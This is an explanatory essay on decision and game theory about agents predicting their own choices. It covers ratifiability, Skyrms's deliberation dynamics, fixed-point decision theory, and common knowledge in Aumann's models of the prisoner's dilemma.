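If Nora starts with x at 0.2, B looks slightly better. Seeing this makes her more confident that she will take B, which makes B look better still, until she is certain of taking it. B is then worth 3.6 to her. If she had started at 0.3, the same reasoning would have led her to A, with an expected value of 9. Her wants, the boxes and the predictor's accuracy are the same in both cases, so here her expectation helps determine which option she takes.

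Her expectation about what she will choose can change which option is better only because of how the prizes compare. If the prize the predictor might put in B were 1 instead of 4, B would be worth 0.9 − 0.8x, and A would be better whatever she expected.

An evidential decision theorist will say she has made a mistake if she ends up with B, because her expected payoff conditional on taking A is 9, compared with only 3.6 for B. A causal decision theorist will answer that by the time she is sure she will take B, box A is probably empty, and choosing it won't change that. I think the answer depends largely on where the 0.2 came from.

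If Nora has always taken B, the predictor probably knew that too, and B is the sensible choice. But if she started at 0.2 by chance, her choice depends entirely on that chance starting point.

### Ratifiable options

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey noticed that some choices undermine themselves, as the merchant's do, and in 1983 he proposed that people should avoid such choices. He had in mind Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing a thousand dollars. Whatever the closed box contains, taking both gets you a thousand dollars more than taking it alone. So if you suppose that you have decided to take only the closed box, taking both still looks better, and you have a reason to change your mind.

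A ratifiable option is one that still looks at least as good as the others on the supposition that the agent has decided on it. In Skyrms's notation, where U(B|A) is the causal expected utility of B on the supposition that the agent does A, an option A is ratifiable if and only if

U(A|A) ≥ U(B|A) for every option B.

The merchant has no ratifiable option. If he supposes that he will go to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 0.1 and Damascus 0.9, and if he supposes that he will stay in Damascus, the values are reversed. Nora has two ratifiable options. If she supposes that she will take A, A is worth 9 and B 0.4, and if she supposes that she will take B, B is worth 3.6 and A 1.

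Skyrms proves that if the agent's conditional credences change smoothly, an option that stays ratifiable right up to the moment when she becomes certain of it has the greatest causal expected utility at that moment. So she won't regret a ratifiable choice as she makes it. That is worth having, but it doesn't help Nora choose between the boxes, since she wouldn't regret either. She could add a rule to take the ratifiable option with the highest U(A|A), which would lead her to A. But U(A|A) is the evidential expected utility of A, so a causal decision theorist would want a reason to use it here after rejecting it as a guide to choice elsewhere.

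Causal and evidential expected utility may still differ once an agent has made up her mind, although some philosophers hoped they would agree by then. Skyrms uses a case like the boxes, with a perfect predictor, to show that no coherent model of deliberation in which conditional credences change smoothly can guarantee agreement. When Nora has all but settled on B, for example, A's expected utility is about 1 causally and 9 evidentially.

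### Deliberation that comes to rest

Instead of asking which choices would survive being made, we can follow the agent's credences as she deliberates. Skyrms did this in a book, *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation*, also from 1990. As Pacuit (2012) explains in *Models of Strategic Reasoning*, the agent starts with a credence in each of her options and uses these to work out their expected utilities. The average of the expected utilities, weighted by her credences, is the "status quo". An option's "covetability" is the amount by which it beats the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't beat it. In one version of the model, her new credence in an option is

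(k × old credence + the option's covetability) / (k + the sum of all covetabilities),

where k is an "index of caution". The larger k is, the more slowly she changes her mind. She then revises her credences about the predictor to match and goes through the steps again.

The agent doesn't just take whichever option looks best at first, because she knows that further thought may change which one that is. As long as she gives this any credence and loses nothing by thinking, it would be incoherent for her to stop deliberating.

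Suppose the merchant starts with x at 0.8 and k is 1. Aleppo is worth 0.26 and Damascus 0.74, so the status quo is worth 0.8 × 0.26 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.356. The covetability of Damascus is 0.384, and his new credence in going to Aleppo is 0.8/1.384, or about 0.58. The next two steps lower it to 0.54 and then 0.52, and it approaches 0.5.

But he has to be cautious enough. Suppose we count survival as worth 10 instead of 1, which changes only the scale, and leave k at 1. His credence then goes from 0.8 to 0.17, then to 0.85, then to 0.15, and never settles. If we raise k to 10, it settles.

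Nora has resting points at 0, at 1 and at the point near 0.23 where the boxes tie. If she starts below the tie she drifts towards 0, and if she starts above it she drifts towards 1. At the exact tie she would stay put, but the slightest change would start her drifting towards 0 or 1. The merchant's resting point of 0.5 is different because his reasoning brings him back to it after small departures.

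Pacuit reports that these resting points are the same for every formula that "seeks the good", not just this one. Such a formula raises the credence of an option only if the option beats the status quo, and raises the total credence of those that do. This formula is awkward in that, if the merchant were certain that he would go to Aleppo, it would take his credence in staying from 0 to 0.44, which no ordinary learning from evidence could do. Skyrms holds that someone absolutely sure of what he will do needn't deliberate, so it is best to apply the model only to people who aren't yet certain.

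### What the merchant does at 0.5

When Nora's credence in taking A gets very close to 1, it is natural to say that she has decided to take A. The merchant's credence of 0.5 is harder to interpret. It might be a decision to leave the matter to chance, a prediction that he is as likely to go as to stay, or indecision.

Skyrms calls the credences a "state of indecision", but also pairs them with a "default mixed act", in which the agent takes each option with a probability equal to her credence in it. On this reading, if time runs out, the merchant goes to Aleppo with probability 0.5. But he can think he is equally likely to go to either city without planning to toss a coin, and he has no such plan. So it seems better to say that he is undecided and has an estimate of what he will do. Something other than the merits of the two cities will have to move him, such as a whim or the sight of a saddled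 horse.

The estimate may be wrong. Suppose he always breaks ties by taking the option that comes first in the alphabet. If he knows this about himself, then when his credence in going to Aleppo is 0.5, he can infer that he will go there. His credence then rises to 1, and the options no longer tie.

Skyrms proves a more general result about agents who are certain that they will take in whatever information they get and then choose an option with the greatest expected utility. If such an agent also knows which option she would choose in every case, including ties, she must be certain that she will choose a ratifiable option. The merchant has no ratifiable option, so he can't know all of this about himself. He can be certain that he will choose rationally and have a credence of 0.5 in choosing each city, but only if he doesn't know how he breaks ties. This limit on self-knowledge is separate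 from the weak thesis, since it comes from how Death responds to him and not from his deliberating.

Once he sets out for Aleppo, he will become confident that Death is there and want to turn back. Skyrms suggests that someone who can see that none of his options is ratifiable may as well ignore ratifiability, take whichever option looks best at the time and put up with the regret. This seems right, because otherwise he would keep changing direction until morning.

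Tossing a real coin might help more. If Death can't predict how it will land, the toss raises the merchant's chance of survival from 10% to 50%, and he won't wish he had chosen a city directly. But Skyrms points out that randomizing may have a drawback, and that the predictor may foresee the toss or even its result.

### Keeping the choice out of its own reasons

Gaifman (1999), in *Self-reference and the acyclicity of rational choice*, would keep the merchant from starting to reason in a circle. In his example, Clive asks Eve to lend him $1,000. Cassandra, an expert with a good record, warns Eve that Clive probably won't repay it in full, and predicts that Eve will lend it anyway. Eve gives Cassandra's opinion a weight of 0.8 and her own earlier opinion 0.2, which makes lending worth −0.86, compared with 0 for refusing. But if Eve refuses, Cassandra's prediction about her is false, which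 lowers Cassandra's weight to 0.7 and makes lending worth 0.36. If Eve lends, the prediction is true, so Cassandra's weight goes up and the value of lending falls below −0.86.

Gaifman also describes the opposite case, which resembles Nora's. The prophet Jonah gives you some advice and adds that he knows you will take it. Taking it would improve his record, which seems to give you a further reason to take it.

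Gaifman's principle is that your reasons for choosing an option may refer to the options but not, in any essential way, to your choosing among them. He makes an exception for what a choice conveys to other people, so you may meet a friend at the airport just to show her that you chose to come. Under this principle, Eve may use Cassandra's warning about Clive but not the prediction about herself, and she should refuse the loan. The principle also excludes option-credences from your reasoning, as Levi and Spohn wanted.

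This is good advice for Eve, because whether Clive repays her does not depend on Cassandra's forecast of what she will do. It is harder for the merchant to follow, because where Death has gone does depend on such a forecast. Gaifman does let people refer to their past choices. So if the merchant has always fled to Aleppo, he could infer that Death has probably gone there and stay in Damascus, without asking what his staying would show. That would end the circle, but only because he would be ignoring relevant evidence, since Death will have foreseen the choices of most people who reason this way. By the same reasoning, if Nora has always taken B, she should take B again.

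Yet Gaifman's answer to Newcomb's problem suggests the opposite advice for Nora. Gaifman thinks you should take only the closed box, because the people who do so keep getting rich, and holds that your choice has a bearing on the prediction even though the prediction is in the past. If we say the same about Nora's boxes, she may use the figures of 9 and 3.6, so she should take A. The merchant would then have 0.1 either way and no reason to prefer either option. So the principle settles Nora's choice only after she has decided whether her choice has any bearing on what is in the boxes, which is more or less what causal and evidential decision theorists were arguing about.

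### The decision as a cause

Spohn's 1977 paper kept credences about one's own acts out of decision models, but he later came to think that agents should sometimes include their own decisions in their causal models. *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion* explains the idea with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay you $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight tonight shows that you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow, which would make you ill for a few hours. You don't have to drink it to be paid, and at noon you will have no reason to, so it seems that you can't intend to drink it.

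Spohn answers that if you decide before midnight, your decision causes both the result of the scan and your drinking the toxin. You should therefore compare deciding to drink with deciding not to, and deciding to drink is better. For Spohn, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so at noon you drink.

The theory treats Newcomb's problem the same way. If your decision causes both the prediction and the act, the act reliably indicates the prediction without causing it, and you should take one box. In Nora's case, the theory favours A by 9 to 3.6, whatever she expected at the start. The merchant gets 0.1 from deciding on either city. He can settle on one and go there without turning back, because being decided rules out second thoughts. This deals with his instability better than ratifiability does.

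But the theory works only if the decision comes before the prediction, and Nora may not have heard of the boxes until after the predictor filled them. Spohn replies that people can be committed to a choice all along and discover this by deliberating, just as they can believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of the account. It looks particularly weak in Nora's case, because if she started at 0.2 and was already committed to something, it was probably B. And if the predictor relied on something that came before any commitment, such as her upbringing, Spohn agrees that the ordinary causal calculation is right.

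### Control as credence that follows desirability

In *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, a doctoral dissertation from Irvine, Herrmann (2023) asks what it is for an agent to regard something as up to her, and proposes that she regards a set of options as under her control if her credences in them follow their desirability. Complete control requires that, for each option, she might learn something that would make it the most desirable, and that on learning it she would become certain that she will take it.

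In Herrmann's example, the titan Hyperion is wondering whether to fight Apollo. He wants to fight unless Apollo's sister Artemis joins in, and he can ask a prophetess whether Artemis will. His credence that he will fight falls to 0 if he hears that Artemis is coming and rises to 1 if he hears nothing. If his credence stayed the same whatever he heard, we would doubt that he thought the fight was up to him.

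On this view, deliberation is the period during which an agent may still learn something that matters. When it ends, she is certain what she will do, and there is no later moment at which she could do otherwise. Herrmann accepts this as a drawback of treating agents as part of nature.

Herrmann measures desirability evidentially, so Nora's boxes are worth 9 and 3.6 whatever she expects to do. If she could learn nothing more, she should already be certain of taking A, with nothing left to deliberate about. If a friend might warn her that any money in A is counterfeit, her credence in taking A could still rise or fall, and the choice would be under her control. But if she starts at 0.2 and drifts towards B, as in Skyrms's model, her credences move away from the more desirable option. Herrmann's test would then count against her having control, even though each step was reasonable by causal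 standards. Herrmann leaves a causal version of the test for future work.

The merchant's options tie at 0.1. When options tie, Herrmann treats which one happens as up to the world rather than the agent, because her deliberation makes no difference to it. So unless the merchant might hear something useful, such as where somebody last saw Death, he doesn't control which city he ends up in. This is an odd conclusion, since he is able to ride to either city, but it fits what happens at 0.5, where his reasons no longer favor either city and something else has to move him.

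### Choosing among self-confirming beliefs

Demski (2023), in *FixDT*, describes a theory in which the agent chooses what to expect. The name is short for "fixed-point decision theory", and Demski gives most of the credit for the ideas to others, starting with Scott Garrabrant. The agent begins with an account of how things would turn out for each set of credences she might adopt, rather than with credences themselves. She must then adopt a fixed point, which is a set of credences that would be correct if she adopted it. If there are several, she should adopt the one with the best results. Acting needs no separate step. If a robot's motor turns on whenever the robot is confident enough that it will, the robot can start the motor by expecting it to start.

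Suppose Nora knows that she will take whichever box has the greater causal expected utility given what she expects. Then being certain that she will take either box, A or B, would lead her to take it. Since either belief would make itself true and A has the better results, she should believe that she will take A. Skyrms's model doesn't offer her this way to avoid the poorer box.

Like Bob, who did the opposite of whatever the machine predicted, the merchant has no credence that would be correct. Demski avoids this by requiring the agent's account to be continuous, so that it changes very quickly around 0.5 but doesn't jump. The merchant then has a fixed point at about 0.5, as in Skyrms's treatment.

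Nora's way out works only if she is free to adopt the belief that she will take A. If she already has good evidence that she will take B, adopting that belief is the leap that Langton objected to in Velleman's account. A causal decision theorist will add that the contents of the boxes are already fixed, so adopting a belief now can't put money in A. Demski makes a similar concession about agents who cooperate because each believes that the other's choice is tied to their own, calling this little better than what evidential decision theory already offers.

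Demski's own main worry is about learning, because an agent sees what happens but not what would have happened if she had expected something else. Demski thinks she can probably learn about "attractive" fixed points, where the world responds to a nearby credence by moving even closer to the fixed point, but not about "repulsive" ones, where it moves away. A reader who reviewed the post sketches how an agent watching two systems, one random and one under her control, could find out which was which, and asks what is wrong with keeping to the attractive points. Demski answers that they can be terrible. In one of the post's examples, a news network publishes honest forecasts of bank runs, but there are always about 5% more runs than it forecast, so its forecasts keep creeping up and the runs increase with them.

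Both of Nora's certainties are attractive, but this may not lead her to A. Suppose she plays every morning without knowing how accurate the predictor is. She expects to take B, takes it, and nearly always finds 4. This gives her no evidence against the idea that A is always empty. Taking A for a few mornings would probably show her that it isn't, but if she cares only about that day's money, she will never have a reason to try.

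## When a player's knowledge of its own choice becomes common knowledge

The predictor had already filled Nora's box before she chose it. In a game, every player is still choosing, and each may be trying to work out what the others will do. Game theorists usually assume that a player knows her own choice, and in some games she can infer everyone else's choice from it.

Suppose Nora and her flatmate are in separate rooms with £1 each. Each can keep the pound or give it to an organiser, who doubles it and passes it to the other person. Nora chooses a row, U (give) or D (keep), and the flatmate chooses a column, L (give) or R (keep). Each cell shows Nora's final amount in pounds, then the flatmate's.

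| | L: flatmate gives | R: flatmate keeps |
|---|---|---|
| U: Nora gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| D: Nora keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets £1 more by keeping, whatever the other does, but both do better if both give than if both keep. The table shows the players' options and winnings, but not what either player knows.

### States and partitions

Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, uses a set of states to represent what players know. Each state specifies what every player does and anything else a player might be unsure of. The simplest model of this game has four states, UL, UR, DL and DR. Each player has a partition, which divides the states into cells. She can't tell apart states in the same cell, and she knows a fact at a state if the fact holds at every state in that cell.

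Aumann adds what he calls a modest assumption, that each player knows which action she chooses. This means that no cell of Nora's can contain both a state where she gives and a state where she keeps. If the players know nothing else, the partitions are

Nora: {UL, UR} and {DL, DR}
Flatmate: {UL, DL} and {UR, DR}

At UL, Nora's cell is {UL, UR}. She gives in both states, so she knows that she gives. The flatmate gives in one and keeps in the other, so Nora doesn't know what the flatmate does.

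Before Nora has decided, a single cell containing all four states would describe her better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) separates this early stage from a later one, at which the players have decided but don't yet know what the others decided. The rule that players know their own actions belongs to the later stage. Bonanno writes in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that game theorists seldom explain whether "chooses" means that a player has acted, will act or has finished deliberating, and takes it to mean that she has irrevocably made up her mind. This reading makes the rule easy to accept, but as a rule about decisions rather than physical actions. If the states described what people physically do, the rule would fail in Anscombe's example, where someone says "Now I press Button A" and presses Button B.

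A player might also commit to letting a coin toss decide her choice, and then she wouldn't know what she was going to do until the coin landed. Aumann suggests counting the commitment itself as her action, since she does know about that.

### From knowledge to common knowledge

To find out what is common knowledge at a state, we start with that state alone. We add every state that some player can't tell apart from it, then every state that some player can't tell apart from one of those, and so on until there is nothing left to add. A fact is common knowledge if it holds at every state in the resulting set. The first round adds the states that somebody considers possible, and the second adds those that somebody thinks somebody might consider possible. If the fact fails at any state in the set, then some claim in the series "everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on"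 is false.

Suppose the true state is UL. Nora can't rule out UR, and the flatmate can't rule out DL. At UR, the flatmate couldn't rule out DR. The set therefore contains all four states, and only what holds at all four is common knowledge.

"Nora knows whether she gives" holds at all four, so it is common knowledge. But "Nora gives" fails at DL and DR, so it isn't common knowledge. The flatmate knows that Nora has made a decision but doesn't know what it is.

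The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this model also assumes that, at every state, Nora knows the flatmate doesn't know her choice. But she might suspect that the flatmate has found out. We can allow for that by adding a fifth state, UL*, in which both give but the flatmate has seen Nora through the window. Nora's cells are now {UL, UR, UL*} and {DL, DR}, and the flatmate has a new cell, {UL*}. At UL* both know that Nora gives, but Nora can't tell this state from UL, so she doesn't know that the flatmate knows. Starting from UL*, the procedure again reaches every state, so her choice still isn't common knowledge.

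If Nora is the only person in the model, whatever she knows is common knowledge, because only her own partition can add states and so the procedure stops at the edge of her cell. She also knows that she knows it, because her cell is the same at every state inside it. This result is trivial, but real people don't always know that they know something. Mr. Hawkins, who had overlooked his plan to go bowling, knew about the plan in some sense but wouldn't have said so until his secretary reminded him.

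### Identical players

Now suppose that Nora and her flatmate are so alike that they are certain to do the same thing. Bonanno reports that people have defended this "identicality assumption" by pointing to the symmetry of the game, or to special cases such as identical twins. The assumption leaves only UL and DR in the model, and each player can tell them apart because each knows her or his own choice.

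At UL, Nora knows that she gives. She gives only in that state, and the flatmate gives there too, so she also knows that the flatmate gives. The flatmate can reason in the same way. Neither player adds another state to UL, so the procedure stops at once, and it is common knowledge that both give. At DR, it is common knowledge that both keep.

Removing only one of the two states wouldn't be enough. If we remove UR but leave DL, Nora's cells are {UL} and {DL, DR}, and the flatmate's are {UL, DL} and {DR}. At UL, Nora knows both choices, but the flatmate can't tell whether Nora gives. The flatmate's cell at UL also contains DL, and Nora's cell at DL also contains DR, so neither choice is common knowledge at UL.

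What the players know also depends on who has decided. Before either has, neither knows whether the outcome will be UL or DR, and they have common knowledge only that they will match. If Nora decides first, she learns what the flatmate will do before the flatmate knows it. This follows from the assumption, strange as it sounds. Her decision doesn't affect the flatmate, but it is perfect evidence of what the flatmate will do, much as the merchant's decision to ride to Aleppo was good evidence that Death would be there. The choices become common knowledge only when the flatmate has decided too.

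The assumption has to be extremely strong to have this effect. Suppose that, whichever option either takes, the other has a one-in-a-thousand chance of taking a different one. UR and DL are then possible, and the procedure reaches all four states again. Nora can be 99.9% sure that the flatmate gives, but the choices are no longer common knowledge. Real twins are never as reliable as the two-state model requires. In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul discuss several weaker notions of "almost common" certainty, which seem better suited to people who are only very alike.

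### Gilboa's warning

A well-known argument for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma assumes that the players are identical. If Nora and the flatmate are bound to make the same choice, they will get either £2 each or £1 each. Since £2 is better, both should give. Gilboa (1993), in *Can Free Choice Be Known?*, argues that whatever we think of this reasoning, the example points to a possible inconsistency in the standard ways of formalizing knowledge and decision. He concludes that formal definitions of "decision", "choice" and "rationality" should avoid assuming that people know their own choices.

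The two-state model illustrates the danger. At UL, Nora knows that she gives and that the flatmate gives. But she knows about the flatmate only because she has decided, so she can't have used this knowledge to decide. And to judge whether giving is rational, she has to consider what she would get if she kept, though she knows she isn't keeping.

In a later version of the paper, which Bonanno quotes, Gilboa limits the warning to the moment of choice. You may be quite sure that you won't decide to jump out of the window tomorrow. Gilboa treats tomorrow's decision as one made by a different "agent" of the same person, so you can have beliefs about it just as you can about anyone else's. He wants to exclude beliefs about what you will choose only within a single "atom of decision". Levi, and Spohn in his later work, set the same limit.

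How far we should follow him depends on what "know" means in these models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as "hard" information, which is always true and which the player would never give up, whatever she learned. That is much stronger than ordinary knowledge and resembles Levi's absolute certainty, which Nora can't coherently have about a choice while she is still deliberating about it. So the warning seems right for a model of someone who is deliberating. But it is no objection to a model of people who have already decided, as long as nobody uses what they know after deciding to explain how they decided.

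Bonanno favours models that record what a player believes *before* she chooses. For example, at both UL and DL Nora might be sure that the flatmate gives, but have no view about what she herself will do. Given those beliefs, keeping is better for her, since it gets her £3 instead of £2. She therefore chooses rationally at DL and irrationally at UL, although her beliefs are the same at both. This approach respects Gilboa's warning. It also seems a more natural way to describe a choice, because the same person with the same opinions could choose either option.

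### Rational players and perfect predictors

Choices can become common knowledge even when the players aren't identical. For Aumann, a player is rational at a state if her action maximizes her expected payoff, given what she knows there. Keeping always gets Nora £1 more than giving, so she isn't rational at UL or UR, where she gives, whatever she expects the flatmate to do. For the same reason, the flatmate isn't rational at UL or DL. If it is common knowledge that both are rational, we can exclude all three of these states. Only DR remains, so it is also common knowledge that both keep.

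In 1984 the economists Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce worked out what common knowledge of rationality implies in general. As Dekel and Gul explain, players will choose only options that survive repeated deletion. We first delete any option that does worse than some alternative no matter what the other players do. Other options may then do worse in the same way in the smaller game that remains, so we delete those too, and repeat until there is nothing more to delete. If each player has only one option left, common knowledge of rationality makes their choices common knowledge too.

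Often more than one option remains. In a game from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two people get 3 each if they both choose the first option, 1 each if they both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. We can imagine that they are trying to meet at one of two cafés. If each has a credence of 1/4 that the other will go to the first café, going there has an expected value of 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, and going to the second has 3/4 × 1 = 0.75. Both choices are rational, so all four states can stay in the model. They have common knowledge that they are rational, but neither knows where the other is going.

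Fourny (2017), in *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, makes the stronger assumption that in all possible worlds, players are rational and know each other's strategies, so that if one of them had chosen differently, the other would have predicted that choice instead. He compares them to the telepaths of a planet in *Star Trek*, who find the prisoner's dilemma easy because they can read each other's minds.

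To find the outcome, Fourny works out how much each player can guarantee herself and eliminates every outcome that gives somebody less. Nora and the flatmate can each guarantee £1 by keeping. This eliminates UR, where Nora gets nothing, and DL, where the flatmate gets nothing. The first round therefore leaves the two-state model, without assuming that the players are identical. With only these outcomes left, giving leads to £2 and keeping to £1, so each player can now guarantee herself £2. The second round eliminates DR, leaving only UL.

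In the same game, then, common knowledge of rationality leads both players to keep, while perfect prediction leads both to give. The players' choices are common knowledge in both cases, so common knowledge alone doesn't determine what they choose. Fourny proves that his procedure leaves at most one outcome, and that any other outcome that is better for one player is worse for another. In some games, though, the procedure eliminates every outcome.

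He also says that the players needn't actually predict each other, since they will act the same way if they merely believe that they do. This is true of each player's own choice, but a false belief wouldn't give them common knowledge. If Nora thinks the flatmate can predict her choice and the flatmate has no such idea, she will probably give and the flatmate will probably keep, leaving her with nothing.

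### Whether players know each other's strategies

Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, argues that Aumann's models already contain something like mind-reading. A strategy is a rule that says what a player does at each state. The flatmate's strategy in the four-state model is to give at UL and DL and to keep at UR and DR. On Aumann's account, if someone told Nora the true state, she would know what everybody does. Frahm infers that she must already know the flatmate's strategy and can therefore adapt her own to it, and that the flatmate can do the same. He concludes that their choices will usually depend on each other, and that in the prisoner's dilemma they will cooperate.

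Nora does know the rule, but she can't learn from it whether the flatmate gives. She knows that the flatmate gives at UL because that is what the "L" stands for. Aumann compares the descriptions of the states to a code book or dictionary, which involves no real knowledge. Someone can know what "rain" and "sunshine" mean without knowing what the weather is.

The flatmate also cannot surprise Nora by switching to another rule. To give at all four states, the flatmate would have to give at UR, which is defined as a state where the flatmate keeps. If Nora is unsure about something, Aumann's method is to split the states until each one specifies it.

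Frahm uses an example about two prisoners, Mary and Joe, to try to separate knowing a strategy from having information. Each chooses a strategy that is the same at every state, either denying the crime or confessing. Their partitions are also the same, with a single cell containing every state, yet neither knows what the other does. Frahm concludes that a partition doesn't show whether a player knows another's strategy. But the example isn't one of Aumann's models, because if Joe doesn't know whether Mary confesses, she must confess in some states and deny the crime in others. Once we split the states to show this and apply the rule that each prisoner knows their own action, we get the four-state model, in which Mary and Joe have different partitions.

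Frahm's best case for cooperation is a story in which the prisoners sit together with their lawyer, who will announce their testimony in court. If one proposes to deny the crime and the other answers by confessing, the first can switch to confessing too. Neither can betray the other, so both deny the crime. This is plausible, but they cooperate because each can hear the other's proposal and respond to it. Nora and her flatmate can't do that from separate rooms, and nothing in the four-state model suggests that they can.

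Frahm's complaint that players can't choose the state is more convincing. Nora can decide whether to give, but she can't decide whether the true state is UL or UR, because that depends partly on the flatmate. The model specifies what she chooses and knows at each state, but it doesn't represent her making the choice.

### Players who predict themselves

Levi objected that the usual assumptions of game theory require players to predict their own choices. As Rabinowicz reports the objection, common knowledge of rationality implies that each player knows that she herself is rational. If she can also work out which options are rational, she knows that she won't take any of the others. In the prisoner's dilemma, Nora would know that she was going to keep her pound before she had decided to, which conflicts with the weak thesis.

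Schick replied that game theorists don't need such a strong assumption. They can assume belief instead of knowledge, since people act on what they believe whether or not it is true. This change alone doesn't help, because Nora would still believe that she was rational. But Rabinowicz suggests that we could safely assume only *mutual* belief in rationality. Each player believes that all the *others* are rational, believes that each of them believes this about everyone else, and so on, but no player has to believe in her own rationality.

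Suppose the flatmate prefers the train whatever anyone else does, Nora wants to travel with the flatmate, and a colleague wants to avoid Nora. Nora believes that the flatmate is rational, so she expects the flatmate to take the train, which makes the train best for her. The colleague believes that Nora is rational and that she believes the flatmate is rational, so the colleague expects her to take the train and takes the bus. No one needs the premise "I am rational", since Nora, for example, can work out which option is best for her without working out whether she will take it.

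Mutual belief does put Nora in a slightly odd position. She believes that her colleague thinks her rational, but she has no opinion about whether the colleague is right, although she presumably has better evidence. If we accept only the weak thesis, however, Nora can think it extremely likely that she will do what she finds best, as long as she isn't certain of it, just as the honest official could be 99.99% sure of refusing the bribe.

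In games with several moves, a player needs to think about her own rationality, because what she should do now may depend on what she will do later. Most defenders of the weak and strong theses allow this, since they restrict only her beliefs about the choice she is making now.

Levi also criticized the assumption of common priors, under which all players start with the same probabilities for the states and come to differ only because they learn different things. Each state includes everyone's actions, so a player's prior assigns probabilities to her own actions, which conflicts with the strong thesis.

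In one of Aumann's examples, two players can each yield or insist. If both yield, they get 6 each. If only one insists, that player gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both insist, they get nothing. Their common prior gives a probability of 1/3 to each of the three outcomes in which at least one player yields. A player whose information leads her to yield thinks the other is equally likely to yield or insist, so her expected payoff is (6 + 2)/2 = 4 from yielding and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 from insisting. A player whose information leads her to insist knows that the other yields, so she gets 7 by insisting and would get only 6 by yielding. Both players are therefore rational at every state.

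Aumann calls such a pattern a correlated equilibrium and proves that players' choices always form one if the players have a common prior and are rational at every state. But the prior also implies the sort of credence that the strong thesis forbids. Before getting her information, each player has a credence of 2/3 that she will yield, since she yields in two of the three outcomes.

Aumann answers that the model describes the game from the point of view of an outside observer, who doesn't know what the players will choose and so includes their choices in the states along with everything else that is uncertain. The players can still choose whatever they want. When a player works out what the others will probably do, her evidence is the information that led to her choice, not the choice itself. She needs the probabilities of her own actions mainly to work out what the *others* think she will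 do. On this reading, the 2/3 is the credence of someone who lacks her information, and she need never have had that credence herself.

This is a good answer about the prior, but it doesn't cover the rule that players know their own actions. Aumann accepts that rule as true of the players themselves, not just of how an observer sees them. For that rule, it still matters that the model describes people who have already decided.

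Rabinowicz doesn't know whether the assumption of common priors can be weakened enough to satisfy the strong thesis without losing the results that depend on it. Aumann's proof suggests a way to do this. It first shows that, given what a player knows in each of her cells, she can't expect to gain by changing her action. It then weights the result for each cell by the cell's probability and adds them up. Those probabilities are only weights, so an observer could supply them. The players need credences only about each other, such as the 1/2 in the example, as long as a single set of probabilities for the states would yield all those credences.

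A player who knew all these credences could still work out the missing one, the probability t that she yields, much as Tom could work out that he was 25% likely to go to Iraq. Both players yield with probability t/2, and only she insists with probability 1 − t. The other player, when yielding, thinks these two outcomes equally likely, so t/2 = 1 − t and t = 2/3. But she needn't adopt 2/3 as her own credence, because she can treat it as what an uninformed observer should think.

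Others besides Levi have criticized common priors. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, calls the assumption controversial and notes that Aumann's result depends on it. Dekel and Gul doubt that the usual reasons for assuming that all players know the model also justify giving them a prior over its states. Aumann defends the common prior assumption, arguing that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities, though they may well have different tastes. He also shows how little we can predict without the assumption. In one of his zero-sum games, two rational players with different priors can each expect to win 3 from the other.

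## How to compare options one knows one will not take

Suppose Nora and her flatmate, in separate rooms, are so alike that they are bound to make the same choice. Both give away their pound and end up with £2, and both know it. To say whether it was rational for Nora to give, we have to compare her £2 with what she would have got by keeping her pound. But she is certain that she isn't keeping it, so her credence in that option is zero.

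To work out the expected value of keeping, we need her credence that the flatmate gives on the supposition that she keeps. If we define this in the usual way, as a ratio, we get

Cr(flatmate gives | Nora keeps) = Cr(flatmate gives and Nora keeps) / Cr(Nora keeps) = 0/0,

which is undefined. Rabinowicz pointed out that people can have a conditional credence without calculating it from a ratio, so Nora may have one here. But then something else has to determine what it is.

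### Three answers in the prisoner's dilemma

How much Nora would have got by keeping depends on what we hold fixed. If we hold the flatmate's choice fixed, Nora would have got £3, because the flatmate gave. If we hold the likeness between them fixed, the flatmate would have kept too, and Nora would have got £1. The two-state model, in which their choices always match, gives no definite figure, because it specifies what happens in each state but not what would have happened there if Nora had chosen differently.

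| What we hold fixed | Both give: what keeping would have brought Nora | Was giving rational? | Both keep: what giving would have brought Nora | Was keeping rational? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flatmate's choice | £3 | No | £0 | Yes |
| The likeness | £1 | Yes | £2 | No |
| Nothing further | No definite sum | No verdict | No definite sum | No verdict |

The first two rows give opposite verdicts, although what Nora does, wins and knows is the same in both.

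Aumann's definition of rationality compares a player's options using only what she knows at the state, but this doesn't avoid the problem. Bonanno points out that if we use her actual beliefs about the others to evaluate an option she didn't take, we already assume that the others would have acted the same way if she had taken it. The definition therefore builds in the £3 answer.

Giving Nora a slight doubt about her own choice doesn't help much. Say she has a credence of 0.002 that she will keep, and let q be the share of it that she assigns to the flatmate giving while she keeps. The ratio is now defined, and keeping is worth 3q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 2q. That is £2.50 if q is 3/4 and £1.50 if q is 1/4. Giving is worth £2, assuming she is sure the flatmate gives if she does. So whether she ought to give depends on how she divides that 0.002, and her near-certainty that she will give doesn't determine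 the division.

The blog post *Logical Counterfactuals & the Cooperation Game* uses a simpler game to argue that such answers reflect what a person knows, not how the world is. Two players each get 10 if both choose A, and nothing otherwise. The first player is going to choose A. Somebody tells the second player either that the first will choose A or that the two of them will inevitably make the same choice. The physical situation is the same in both cases, but the second player treats the first player's choice as fixed in the first case and as varying with her own in the second.

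In that game she should choose A whichever she hears. Nora's best choice, however, depends on what she hears. She does better by keeping if she hears only that the flatmate will give, but by giving if she hears only that they will choose alike. Both may be true, and if she hears both, she can infer that she will give. A comment under the post suggests that we can then ask which choice is best only by constructing a new situation in which she lacks this knowledge.

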